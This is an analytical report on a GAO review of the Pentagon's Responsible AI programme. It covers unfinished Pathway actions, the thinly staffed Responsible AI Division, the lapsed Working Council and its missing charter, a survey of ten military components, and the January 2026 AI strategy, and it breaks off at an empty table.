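The 2023 strategy is unlikely to have made many of the planned actions obsolete. GAO describes it as supporting Responsible AI, mainly through better data management, and the Inspector General names only the 2018 and 2020 strategies as replaced. It may have left the components less time for the Pathway, since they had to do much of the work for both.

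Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is a more likely cause. EconoTimes reported that it directed CDAO to make sure DOD's existing AI policy guidance agreed with its orders. GAO says the strategy also called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military uses, and made models' objectivity a main criterion for buying them. Standard contract language drafted before 2026 would probably need rewriting to meet these demands. The strategy should affect an action to build a testing framework much less, since the military still has to test whether its software works.

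CDAO does not seem to have cancelled the plan, since it was still recording actions as incomplete in April, three months after the strategy came out. DoD has also kept the toolkit, but now calls it the "Reliable" AI Toolkit on its front page, which preserves the abbreviation RAI. DoD still says there that the toolkit helps projects follow the AI Ethical Principles, though the new name mentions only one of those five principles.

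DOD could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing the list of 64 actions and marking each as finished, under way or dropped, with a reason for any it had dropped. GAO's two recommendations to the Secretary of Defense concern the Working Council's charter and the Responsible AI Division's staff, so DOD could carry out both without publishing such a list or doing any more work on the 29 unfinished actions.

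## Staffing of the Responsible AI Division

CDAO's Responsible AI Division coordinates work on the Pathway, maintains the toolkit and advises the rest of DOD on responsible AI. DOD authorised ten posts for it in a 2023 resourcing memo. Bot Mutiny reported that CDAO had filled three of them by February 2026, and that its officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the other seven while the office restructured.

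### The division's growing list of duties

The division's first chief, Diane Staheli, joined from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, shortly before DOD issued the Pathway in 2022. In an interview published as CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022), she described CDAO's role as synchronising and coordinating other people's work. Her plans were still large for a small team, and included tools for software developers, managers and senior leaders, a curriculum for the whole department, and a consortium of universities to train future specialists. She also planned to expand the team.

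The division took on more work under her successor, Matthew Johnson. According to CDAO's *Matthew Johnson Biography* (2025), it was DOD's main technical adviser on responsible AI and had written the department's guidance on generative AI. Johnson also represented the United States on NATO's Data and AI Review Board and co-chaired a working group on risk management for the federal council of chief AI officers. A later biography, the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, adds that the division led DOD's red-teaming of the most advanced AI models.

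Some of this work is a good use of a few experts. If many components use the same commercial model, one thorough test can save each of them from running its own. The work for NATO and the White House also has value, but it takes time from DOD's own projects. EconoTimes reported that GAO linked the Working Council's long gap in meetings partly to a government-wide effort on AI risk management, probably the one Johnson helped lead.

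The division's remaining job is to help components directly, which is the hardest part to do with few people. For example, when the drone team chooses its acceptable error rate for snow, someone who has worked with several similar projects could explain what the other teams chose and which of them regretted it. That might take an afternoon, plus the time to read the team's test results.

### What GAO reported about the ten posts

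Bot Mutiny reports that the authorised posts included an AI ethicist, and Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that they also included specialists in systems engineering and programme management. The mixture makes sense because an ethicist could help a team work out whom its software might harm, but the team would need an engineer to design a test for that harm.

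Bureaucracy Times noted that GAO does not identify the seven vacant posts, so it is unclear whether DOD had an AI ethicist in the division in February. The count of three may also leave out some people who were doing the work, since contractors or staff on loan from other offices might not occupy any of the ten posts. CDAO's Policy Branch and Capabilities and Development Branch also have roles in responsible AI, and the restructuring could move some of the division's duties to them.

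Some press coverage makes the finding sound broader than it is. The summary of *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) refers to the office DOD "tapped in 2022" to oversee responsible AI, which a reader could easily take to mean all of CDAO. The ten posts belong to one division of CDAO, which is much larger. NPR quoted GAO's statement that the Pentagon "is unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" but left out the restructuring, so the vacancies sound permanent. The forecast CDAO officials gave GAO was for a period of reorganisation, although they don't seem to have said when it would end.

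### Why the posts were empty

The restructuring followed CDAO's move under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025. Managers often hold posts open during a reorganisation until they know which ones they will keep, so the restructuring could plausibly explain why vacancies lasted, but not how seven of the ten posts became vacant.

NPR, Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes give no staffing figure for any earlier date. The division may have had ten people in 2024 and lost seven of them, or it may never have had more than a handful. If people left, DOD should find out why before hiring replacements who might leave too. If CDAO never hired more people, the cause may be the budget, the hiring process or the priority that managers gave the division.

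There is good evidence that CDAO as a whole lost staff in 2025. In the spring, DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* described an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff, based on interviews with anonymous current and former officials. Those who left included the heads of mission analytics and of the Defense Digital Service, and the acting head of acquisition and assurance. One official called the organisation "clearly in crisis" and said people were leaving either through the administration's workforce cuts or by choice. A defence official replied that many of the changes matched staff better to the office's functions and that those leaving had opportunities in the private sector.

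CDAO later abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'* reports an official's statement to DefenseScoop that this would have "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had technical staff. The official would not say where the directorate's employees had gone. Margie Palmieri, one of CDAO's earliest employees and several times its acting head, also left. CDAO head Douglas Matty left in December 2025 after about eight months to work on the Golden Dome missile defence programme, and Mapes took over temporarily, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

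None of these reports mentions anyone leaving the Responsible AI Division. Johnson was its chief in mid-2025 and still held the title in the later biography. Given the scale of the losses around it, the small team probably lost people too, but that is an inference.

The hiring freeze is a more direct explanation, because it covered the whole department. Hegseth imposed it on 28 February 2025, with possible exemptions for posts essential to national security, public safety or immigration enforcement. A few weeks later, Palmieri told staff by email that CDAO was still under the freeze and would work with managers to see which hires might qualify for an exemption. DefenseScoop obtained the email and reported on it in *Internal email highlights how CDAO is responding to DOGE-inspired workforce reduction campaign*. Palmieri wrote that the latest guidance allowed offices to fill national security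 posts with temporary staff, re-employed retirees or people on loan, and that CDAO had not dismissed any probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires.

The freeze made hiring harder but not impossible. It began at least 14 months after the resourcing memo, so any post still empty by then had initially gone unfilled for another reason.

DOD's targets for the Pathway offer a clue about when the delays began. Bureaucracy Times reported that the department planned to finish 56% of the 64 actions by the end of fiscal 2024 and 76% a year later. In April 2026 it had finished 35, or just under 55%. Unless CDAO reopened some actions, DOD must have missed the first target in September 2024, five months before the freeze, though possibly by a single action. If it came that close, it completed almost nothing in the next 19 months, which would fit a sudden loss of staff. If it fell well short,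 the work was already slow before the cuts. Components were responsible for many of the actions, so staff shortages there could equally explain a delay.

Most likely, the freeze and the restructuring kept posts empty, and some were already vacant because of departures or slow hiring. CDAO could settle this by publishing the number of filled posts for each year since 2023.

### How far three people can reach

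DOD had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, or 126 for each of the division's three filled posts. If CDAO had filled all ten posts, there would have been about 38 use cases for each. If the count is incomplete, as officials suspected, both ratios are too low.

These ratios measure the division's reach rather than its workload, because it does not review every use case. Many projects may never need help from CDAO. A supply office with a simple forecasting tool could probably manage with the toolkit alone, while one difficult targeting project might occupy an expert for weeks.

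GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) counted 40 DOD components with published civilian personnel budgets. That is about 13 components for each filled post in the division, compared with four if all the posts were filled. A staff member covering four components could know each one's Responsible AI lead and main projects, but one covering 13, in addition to working on the toolkit, red-teaming and outside committees, would spend most of their time answering email. Some of the 40 may need little help, such as the commissaries, which run grocery stores for military families. Czyz told NPR that the staff was "a very small number of folks" for the whole department.

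### The help that officials asked for

NPR reports that officials in GAO's survey said they could do more to incorporate responsible AI if they had better access to expertise on DOD's guidelines, or to staff who knew them. It doesn't report how many of the ten said so. The officials answered the survey by mid-August 2025, six months before GAO counted the division's posts.

The officials who made this request already had the guidelines, which are public, and the toolkit, which had been available for almost two years. They lacked people who could apply these documents to a particular system, such as someone who could judge how much testing is enough for a prototype or which of the toolkit's tools suits a given kind of sensor.

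More staff in the division could also help with a problem the Marine Corps reported, the lack of Responsible AI tools on classified systems. An engineer with the right clearance could work on that, though the people who run the classified networks would also have to approve the software. Extra staff could do less about companies' secrecy about their models, which depends mainly on what contracts require.

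### Whether a small central office is enough

There is a reasonable case for keeping the division small. Components already carry out most of the Pathway, know their own systems, and have staff present when project managers make decisions. A central office with dozens of reviewers could also slow projects down and lead components to treat responsible AI as someone else's responsibility. On this view, CDAO needs only a few capable people to write shared tools and guidance, and the vacancies matter much less than the ratio of 126 suggests.

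For that to work, each component with serious AI projects would need someone who knows the guidelines, can judge a technical test and has enough time for the work. That person would also need some independence from the managers whose projects are under review. The Responsible AI leads may or may not fit that description. GAO found in 2023 that DOD can't fully identify its AI workforce, so DOD cannot say how many such people it has.

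Small agencies would depend much more on the division than large ones. In September 2025, according to GAO, the Navy had more than 200,000 civilian employees, while DOD's Test Resource Management Center had 23. The Navy can afford its own team of AI specialists, but a small agency with one or two AI projects is unlikely to hire any.

The workforce cuts have made the condition harder to meet. About 110,000 civilians left DOD within a year of Hegseth taking office, and the department hired about 30,000, a net loss of just over 10%, according to Defense One (2026). Component officials told GAO that the cuts had brought some early benefits, such as better organisation, but had also strained capacity. None of this shows that components lost their Responsible AI leads in particular, but a short-staffed component is likely to give its lead more duties, and responsible AI is easy to postpone when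 nobody outside is asking about it.

Components with weapons projects could once rely more on another outside check, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons testing in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 106 civilian employees to 30 posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He said an internal review had found redundant functions there. GAO warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the staff shortage continued. Staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

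The officials' survey answers also suggest that components don't have enough expertise, since the officials work in components and asked for more. But components could hire their own experts, so the answers don't specifically support enlarging the division.

However, some work can only be done well centrally. A component can measure its own projects, for example, but it can't set a common measure for all the others. In 2022 Staheli wanted to measure whether her team's efforts were having any effect, as well as count completed actions. By 2026 CDAO was still counting actions and had no metrics for how well DOD was implementing responsible AI, according to Bureaucracy Times's account of GAO's findings.

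The case for a small office is sound, but it does little to justify filling only three posts. DOD had already chosen a small office when it authorised ten people to support more than 700,000 civilians as well as the armed forces. It set that number in 2023, before the division took on the generative AI toolkit.

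## The Responsible AI Working Council and its missing charter

The central division has so few people that components depend heavily on each other for advice about responsible AI. They are supposed to get that advice through the Responsible AI Working Council, but the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO found that the council still has no charter to set out its roles, responsibilities and how often it meets.

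### What DOD created the council to do

Hicks set up the council in her May 2021 memo and gave a list of Department of Defense (DOD) organisations 14 days to name representatives at the rank of O-6 (a colonel, or a captain in the Navy) or the civilian equivalent. The list included the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, the General Counsel, the Inspector General, the comptroller, and the offices for weapons testing and privacy. Such a broad membership makes sense because DOD's buyers, lawyers and testers need to agree on, for example, which records of training data to ask contractors for.

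The list omitted four of the ten components that GAO later surveyed: Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They may have joined since, because the memo allowed the Joint AI Center, CDAO's predecessor, to approve more members. The center had to train the first representatives within 30 days of their selection.

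The memo gave the council five months, until late October 2021, to write the Pathway, design a framework for developing experts in responsible AI, and recommend ways to build responsible AI into the requirements for AI purchases. Hicks called the council an "initial" working body and left its later role to be defined in the Pathway. Bot Mutiny reports that the council has since served as DOD's permanent working-level group on responsible AI.

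Under the memo, the council could draft plans and make recommendations, but it could not approve policy, spend money or overrule a component. Hicks signed the Pathway herself. GAO describes the council as a forum to "discuss and resolve" problems, and colonels can resolve a lot, for instance by agreeing to use the same template. But a colonel usually can't commit a service's budget, and if the Army and the Navy disagree, someone more senior has to decide.

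The next level up is probably the CDAO Council, which CDAO's official timeline lists among the developments of 2022 and 2023. The new office had inherited more than 20 working groups and other forums from the organisations that merged into it. Palmieri, then its deputy head, said CDAO had decided to "simplify" by bringing them under one council, DefenseScoop reported. The head of CDAO chaired this council and used it to collect views from across the department before taking proposals to the Deputy Secretary. The Working Council had belonged to the Joint AI Center, so it was probably one of these inherited groups. The change must have saved senior officials some time, but it may also have made it easier to overlook a working group that had stopped meeting.

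### The gap in meetings

The council did not meet for between seven and eleven months. It stopped meeting during GAO's audit, which had started in September 2024. It resumed in the month that GAO's survey closed and CDAO moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Either event could have prompted the restart, but there is no direct evidence that either did.

CDAO officials blamed other priorities. EconoTimes mentions the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management, but CDAO released the toolkit too early for it to explain the whole gap.

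EconoTimes doesn't name the government-wide effort. The best candidate is still the working group that Johnson co-chaired for the federal council of chief AI officers. It is unclear what that group produced.

Another candidate is the work of applying the government's own risk rules. In memo M-25-21, OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to have a plan for discontinuing "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, if it performs poorly. An agency that can't properly reduce the risks must stop using the system. OMB issued the memo in April 2025, months after the council stopped meeting, but it replaced a 2024 memo on the same subject, so officials may already have been busy with the earlier rules. The two candidates could also be parts of the same effort, since OMB chairs the council of chief AI officers.

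Neither priority is a very good reason to stop meeting, because the council's members needed to discuss both. CDAO was writing the toolkit for their project teams, and an afternoon spent on a draft would have helped both the toolkit and the council. More likely, the same few people ran the council, worked on the toolkit and represented DOD on outside committees, and when they ran short of time, a meeting with no fixed date was the easiest to drop.

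### What the components missed

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". Bot Mutiny describes two of these cases.

Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work from the Pathway. The Joint Staff does not command the services, so it often has to get things done by agreement. Bot Mutiny doesn't identify the actions that caused trouble, but the requirements tenet provides a possible example. If the Joint Staff wanted standard wording on responsible AI for requirements that several services share, the services, the lawyers and the testers would all have to accept it. All of them have seats on the Working Council, but without meetings, the Joint Staff would have to negotiate with each of them separately and return to those who had already agreed whenever another asked for a change.

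The Air Force was building its own governance structure and had trouble finding out how other components ran theirs. Someone designing a review board would want to know who chairs the Army's board, which projects it examines and how long a review takes. Components could put much of this information in a shared folder, and CDAO's Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons of this kind. Meetings would still be useful, because people are more willing to talk about what went wrong than to write it down for the whole department.

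These accounts are fairly weak evidence of harm. The officials were giving their opinion of what would have helped, and neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes reports any estimate of the time or money lost. The "four components" are also not four of the ten in GAO's survey, which did not include the Joint Staff. But the two problems are specific and of the kind a working council exists to solve.

### GAO's case for a charter

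GAO's argument begins with DOD's decision to leave most of the work to its components, which then need a regular way to coordinate. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) lists eight leading practices for collaboration between agencies, which also apply to components of the same agency. GAO probably used these practices to judge the council, because its criticism closely matches two of them, on clear roles and on written agreements.

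The table applies all eight practices to the Working Council. The practice names come from the Simons Center's *GAO reports on leading practices to enhance interagency collaboration*. GAO did not make the comparisons.

| Practice | How the Working Council compares |
|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | The Pathway has shared goals, but the tasks in the council's founding memo were all due in 2021 |
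| Ensure accountability | CDAO tracks unfinished actions, but no charter makes anyone answer for a missed meeting |
| Bridge organisational cultures | Lawyers, testers, budget officials and military officers all have seats, and the first members were due to receive the same training |
| Identify and sustain leadership | CDAO took over from the Joint AI Center in 2022 and has changed heads several times since |
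| Clarify roles and responsibilities | No charter defines them |
| Include relevant participants | Membership is broad, but the original list left out several agencies with AI projects |
| Leverage resources and information | The Air Force struggled to get other components' practices |
| Develop and update written guidance and agreements | The founding memo still refers to two organisations that have since merged into CDAO |

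The council does reasonably well on membership but poorly on anything that depends on an up-to-date document. It stopped meeting once when its organisers were busy, and it still has no charter requiring them to hold meetings the next time they are. GAO therefore concluded that the council "is at risk of lapsing again" without one, and recommended that CDAO issue a charter, which DOD has agreed to do.

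### Whether a charter would prevent another gap

A written schedule would make it easier to tell when a meeting is late. If the charter called for a meeting every three months, members could complain in the fourth month, and an auditor could check the dates. The council's last gap between meetings could exceed half a year without breaking any charter rule.

CDAO's history also gives GAO's argument some support, since CDAO and the Chief Information Officer were in dispute over infrastructure while CDAO's own charter was overdue. The Working Council could have similar disputes if, for example, the Joint Staff and CDAO each expected the other to organise work on requirements.

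But the same history shows that DOD often misses written deadlines, including those a Deputy Secretary set for CDAO's charter and the Pathway. DOD could also fail to follow a rule about quarterly meetings. More importantly, officials said the council stopped because of other work, and a charter would not reduce that work or fill the division's vacancies. GAO made a separate recommendation about staffing. If DOD wrote the charter but left the posts empty, the remaining staff would have one more duty.

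That duty need not be heavy. Preparing an agenda, running a two-hour meeting and following up might take one person a week, or about a month a year for quarterly meetings. Even three people could probably manage this if their managers considered it important, so priority may matter more than staffing.

It is unclear how much priority the council now has. The Congressional Research Service quotes supporters of CDAO's move under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who called it a step towards a "uniform, AI-first push". Such a push could help the council by giving components more reason to compare notes. But its main aim is to adopt AI faster, and NPR reported that Hegseth complained in January about "committee cycles measured in months and years". Some managers will probably see the council as one of those committees, and they could comply with a charter by sending a junior employee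 to a short meeting that makes no decisions.

A charter would therefore probably keep the council from again going a long time between meetings without anyone having to explain why. It is much less likely to make the meetings useful unless it also covers what the council does in them and who does the work.

### What the charter should contain

GAO wants the charter to define the council's roles, its responsibilities and the frequency of its meetings. Federal law requires more of committees that include outside advisers, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the president. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the charter of such a committee must include:

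- its objectives and duties
- the official it reports to and the agency that supports it
- the estimated number and frequency of its meetings
- its estimated annual cost, in both money and staff time.

These charters generally expire after two years unless the government renews them. They are also useful to outsiders such as GAO, which reviewed organisations' charters, laws, executive orders and agency documents to describe the roles of federal AI oversight and advisory groups.

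The act doesn't apply to the Working Council if all its members are government employees, but DOD could still copy the act's charter format. The estimate of staff time would be the most valuable part, because CDAO would have to decide who would organise the meetings and what other work that person would give up. An expiry date would also help, because if the 2021 memo had expired after two years, someone would have had to notice that the deadlines for all the council's tasks had passed.

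The charter should also address the problems that the Joint Staff and the Air Force described. For the Joint Staff, it could list the matters that representatives may settle themselves and require any other dispute to go to the CDAO Council within, say, 30 days. For the Air Force, it could require each component to share its governance documents and templates, with a copy on the classified network for teams that work there. A rule that the chair can postpone a meeting only by setting a new date would make it harder for the council to lapse again.

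DOD also has to decide who signs the charter. CDAO could issue one fairly quickly, as GAO recommends, but it has no authority over the services whose officers would have to attend. The Deputy Secretary has that authority, and the services would find a charter with that signature harder to ignore. Getting the signature could take much longer, though, judging by how long CDAO waited for its own charter. The council could start with a charter from CDAO and ask for the Deputy Secretary's signature when the first renewal is due.

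## How ten military organisations applied the guidelines

GAO surveyed ten components on how they had applied the guidelines and asked each about one AI project. All ten had taken at least one step on the governance tenet. But four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI after deployment. NPR's headline that the guidelines "aren't always followed" fits some of these answers much better than others.

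### How the survey worked

Bot Mutiny names the ten components. Five are the department's military services: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps. Three are agencies: the Defense Intelligence Agency; the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps; and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. The other two, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, are combatant commands.

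The ten organisations are sensible choices for a review of risky uses, because they all fight, gather intelligence or deal with dangerous weapons. The survey therefore provides little information about AI in the agencies that handle supplies and pay. It also leaves out CDAO's own programmes, such as the Maven Smart System.

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes. GAO's project summaries go up to March 2026, so a summary may describe a project that had changed considerably since the official answered the survey.

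GAO calls the survey "nongeneralizable", meaning its results can't be used to estimate how common a problem is across DOD. Even a random sample of ten would give a very imprecise estimate for DOD's 378 use cases. If four of the ten had a problem, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%, or roughly 45 to 280 use cases. GAO's sample wasn't random, and it gave the Army, which has hundreds of thousands of soldiers, the same weight as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. A single project also can't represent everything a service does with AI.

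Ten cases can still show that a problem exists and help explain it. For example, if an official reports that a tool is missing from a classified network, DOD can investigate without knowing how many other teams lack it.

### Target recognition, counter-camouflage and agents

GAO describes all ten use cases in an appendix and says they include automatic target recognition and agentic AI. NPR reports that others process surveillance or improve tactical decisions. A caption in NPR's article mentions counter-camouflage and calls three pictured projects weapons. One of the three appears to be for counter-camouflage and the other two appear to be for target recognition.

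The survey asked about continuous monitoring in all ten projects, but monitoring would mean something different in each. Target recognition is the simplest case because the team can track how often analysts reject the boxes the software draws, as in the surveillance drone example.

That method works less well for counter-camouflage software, which looks for things an enemy has hidden. An analyst may not be able to tell from the picture whether the software is right. Missed objects are a bigger problem, because the software draws no box for the analyst to reject. During testing, the team can hide its own vehicles under netting and count how many the software finds. In a war, the team would need other evidence, such as a second type of sensor or reports from troops who later reach the site. The enemy will also change its camouflage once it realises the old kind no longer works, so the software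 could get worse even if nobody alters it.

Agentic AI is software that carries out tasks for a user, often in several steps. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) describes Agent Network, a set of such tools. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The Pentagon said in its announcement that Agent Network does not select targets autonomously. The announcement came ten months after GAO's survey closed, so Agent Network may not be the agentic project that GAO examined.

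If an agent of this kind runs 20 searches, discards most of the results and gives a commander three options, the commander can judge those three but can't see a better one that the agent discarded. To monitor the agent properly, the team would have to log its searches and discarded results and have someone read a sample of the logs. This takes far longer than checking a box drawn on an image. An official who told GAO that a project would have continuous monitoring could have meant any of these methods, or a much weaker one.

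### What the officials answered

EconoTimes gives the fullest set of totals, and NPR and Bot Mutiny report the same figures for the questions they cover.

| Subject | Answers | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Governance tenet | All 10 had taken at least one step | How much the step achieved |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to | Whether the bodies were meeting |
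| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up | How far they had got |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified risks, 4 had not | Whether the six had reduced the risks, and whether the four had looked for any |
| Requirements | 4 said theirs did not align with the tenets | What the requirements lacked |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know | Who would do it and what they would measure |

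The results on governance are the best in the survey, but they are the easiest to achieve on paper. The oversight bodies exist "in guidance", so a component could count one as soon as it had written, or even started writing, a document creating it. The Responsible AI Working Council also formally existed during the months when it did not meet.

Oversight activities, such as reviewing a project before its first field test, serve the tenet's purpose more directly than oversight bodies do. Nine components had started work on oversight bodies but only seven on activities, so at least two had started on a body but not on activities. This may be because a board needs members before it can review anything. Bot Mutiny says the components had made progress "to varying degrees", which could mean anything from a draft memo to a board that regularly sends projects back for more testing.

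Four officials reported requirements that did not align, four had identified no risks, and three were unsure about monitoring. The totals don't show how much these answers overlapped. They could all have come from the same four projects, leaving the other six with none of these problems, or they could have been spread across all ten.

DOD would need to respond differently depending on whether the gaps were limited to four projects or spread across all ten. If only four were struggling, one of the few experts in the Responsible AI Division could visit each of them. Gaps in all ten would suggest that the guidelines are unclear or hard to apply, which visits to individual teams would do little to fix. GAO could show which is true by publishing each project's answers in a grid, with the names removed if necessary.

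### Tools missing from classified networks

Some officials also described obstacles. Bot Mutiny cited a Marine Corps response that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment. This mainly obstructs the lifecycle tenet, because a team can't manage risk with DOD-developed tools it can't run.

DOD keeps its classified information on networks that are separate from the public internet. If a Marine Corps team trained target recognition software on classified images, the team could read the toolkit's questions on an ordinary computer and even print them, but it probably couldn't write its answers there. An enemy who read an answer such as "The software misses launchers under white netting" would know how to hide a launcher, so the team would have to keep that answer on the classified network. If the toolkit's forms weren't available there, someone could copy them out by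 hand, though this would be tedious.

Software is harder to replace. A program that flags images unlike the training data has to run where the images are, because the team can't move classified images to it. Security staff would first need to check the program's code and any other code it relies on, and they might have to repeat this after each update. CDAO left this work to the teams when it released the toolkit.

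To get around the problem, the team could write its own version of the tool, but that would take time and the result would probably be worse. It could also test the software on unclassified images of similar objects, but the results might not hold for the real ones. A better solution would be for one office to get the most useful tools approved for classified networks and share them with every component.

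The missing tools matter more because much of the military's work on intelligence and targeting is classified, so the teams that can't use them are likely to include some whose mistakes would do the most harm. But a team doesn't need special software to write an error rate into its requirements or decide who will monitor the system, so the lack of tools doesn't excuse failing to do either.

### Models that buyers cannot inspect

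According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force said in its response that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or other characteristics. The traceable principle requires openness about data and methods. Of the tenets, warfighter trust suffers most from this lack of transparency, because it depends on tests whose results people can believe.

A buyer can test a model without seeing inside it. The Air Force could give target recognition software 1,000 of its own images and count the mistakes. It could also check the confidence scores by taking 200 boxes scored at about 90% and seeing whether about 180 were right. For many purposes this is good evidence, arguably better than a company's description of how it built the model.

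The buyer can't be sure what the test measured. Suppose that, unknown to the Air Force, the company had already used 400 of the 1,000 images to train the model. The software might be right on 99% of those and on 80% of the images it had never seen. Its overall score would be about 88%, but its accuracy for pilots and analysts in the field, where every image is new, would be 80%. If testers had a list of the training images, they could remove the 400 and recalculate the score in an afternoon. Otherwise, they would have to collect new images that the company could not have had, which is expensive if the target is a rare foreign launcher.

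Secrecy also makes it harder to decide what to test. If testers know that a model was trained mostly on desert images, they can concentrate on forests and snow. Otherwise they have to spread the same budget over every kind of terrain and may miss the one where the model fails. If the company changes the model without explaining how, the testers can't tell which of their old results still apply.

Training data can be a large part of a product's value, so a company may keep it secret for fear that details given to the government will reach a competitor. Some companies may not have the information because they built their product on another company's model. A contract could address the first problem by letting an independent tester examine the records under a promise of confidentiality. The second is harder because a company can't hand over information it never had, but DOD could consider this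 when it chooses a supplier.

Other parts of DOD have probably faced the same problem, but they have no dependable way to learn from each other's contracts. In a separate review of how federal agencies buy AI, officials at DOD and three other agencies told GAO that they weren't prepared to collect lessons from their purchases because agency policy did not require it. GAO said agencies could be missing good practices, such as contract terms on data rights and testing. If an Air Force contracting officer persuaded a company to open its training records, the Navy might negotiate with the same company a month later without knowing about it.

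Only one component reported each of these obstacles, so they may be rare, or other officials may have had the same trouble and not mentioned it. A team running a proprietary model on a classified network could face both, with neither the company's records nor the tools that might partly make up for them.

### Whether the officials followed the guidelines

NPR opens its article by saying that, according to officials, the Pentagon's projects "don't always closely adhere" to the guidelines. This goes a little beyond the answers NPR describes, because the officials answered narrower questions about matters such as requirements and monitoring. The broader judgment is NPR's, and the answers support it better on some questions than on others.

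Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. This suggests that those teams were following the guidelines, because the lifecycle tenet requires teams to manage risks, and they have to identify them first. NPR puts the figure first, and a reader could easily mistake it for bad news. The four officials who reported no identified risks are more of a concern. A simple office tool might have very few risks, but any target recognition software can miss a target or mark the wrong object, and a team that found no risk in such software would probably not have looked hard enough.

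The four answers about requirements are better evidence for NPR's reading, because they concern something one of the tenets explicitly calls for. EconoTimes states the finding more strongly than NPR, reporting that in those four cases no requirements matched the tenets at all.

Some officials may have had innocent reasons for answering no. A prototype may not have formal requirements yet. A requirement to detect 90% of launchers in snow serves the reliable principle very well, but an official might not think of it as a responsible AI requirement if it never uses the term. The question was also awkward, because it is hard to see how the requirements for targeting software could align with a tenet about working with universities and allies. An official who took the question literally might have answered no for a project that met all five ethical principles.

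GAO's Czyz gave NPR another explanation, which was that some of the projects were in early stages. This is a reasonable defence for the answers on monitoring. A team that is still choosing its training data may not know which unit will use the software, let alone who will monitor its error rate. Answering "don't know" also leaves open the possibility of continuous monitoring, and none of the ten officials said there would be none.

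The defence that projects were at an early stage is much weaker for requirements. Teams write requirements near the start of a project, when adding a principle costs very little. If they add one two years later, the contractor may have to redesign the product and will expect to be paid for it. If the four projects without aligned requirements were at an early stage, their teams still had time to add the tenets cheaply, but that doesn't explain why they had left them out. NPR doesn't report which projects were at an early stage, so these four may not have been among them.

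The two reported obstacles also make "followed" a potentially misleading word, since it suggests that officials had a choice. A team may not use the toolkit because its network doesn't have it, rather than because the team can't be bothered. Many of the officials seem to have been willing, since they asked for better access to people who know the guidelines. Officials who gave poor answers weren't admitting to breaking a rule, since the tenets come from a memo.

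The officials had a reason to make their projects look good, because they were describing them to an auditor that reports to Congress. Their favourable answers are therefore less believable than their admissions, and are weak evidence that NPR was too harsh. The seven who expected continuous monitoring were making a prediction, and monitoring is easy to cut when money runs short. An auditor who examined the projects' files and interviewed their testers might well have found more gaps than the officials reported.

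EconoTimes describes the safeguards as "uneven", which is closer to the evidence. Nearly all the components had started on governance, but several projects had not translated the tenets into requirements or decided how monitoring would work. The survey doesn't show that any of the ten systems is dangerous. The quality of a project's documentation doesn't establish how well its software works, such as whether it can tell a fuel truck from a launcher.

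### When the officials answered

The survey was open for 64 days, and the Working Council was paused for at least 50 of them. DOD had also been under a hiring freeze since February. During the pause, officials who were unsure how to write a requirement could not ask colleagues from other services at a council meeting, and components could not easily hire people who knew how. The results may therefore understate what the same teams could do with normal support.

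The council has since resumed its meetings, but components may still find it hard to get help. In November 2026 an anonymous source suggested to Vincent that several senior roles in the renamed CDAO were unfilled.

The answers were also old by the time Congress received them, because GAO published its report 14 months after the survey closed. An early project could have become a working system in that time. The three officials who didn't know about monitoring may have arranged it by then, or their software may have gone into use without it. GAO could find out with fairly little effort by asking officials from the same ten projects the same questions again.

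All ten officials answered at least four months before Hegseth issued the January 2026 strategy, so their answers can't be evidence of its effects, although news reports in October presented the two together. The survey is more useful as a baseline for how far the ten projects had got with the guidelines before the department's leaders told everyone to move faster. A second survey would show whether the new priorities had changed anything.

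## The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

On 9 January 2026, almost five months after GAO's survey closed, Hegseth sent DOD's leaders and commanders a six-page memo, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. It set out how DOD would become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). People were supposed to ask how they would have designed a procedure if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it, rather than just add AI to existing work.

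DOD had already promised to adopt AI quickly. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts the January 2026 strategy as the third such strategy in four years and notes that the 2023 version also favoured commercial models. The new strategy is much more specific about who must do what and by when.

### Seven projects and their deadlines

The strategy relies on seven "pace-setting projects", which are meant to show the rest of the department how fast it can move.

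| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
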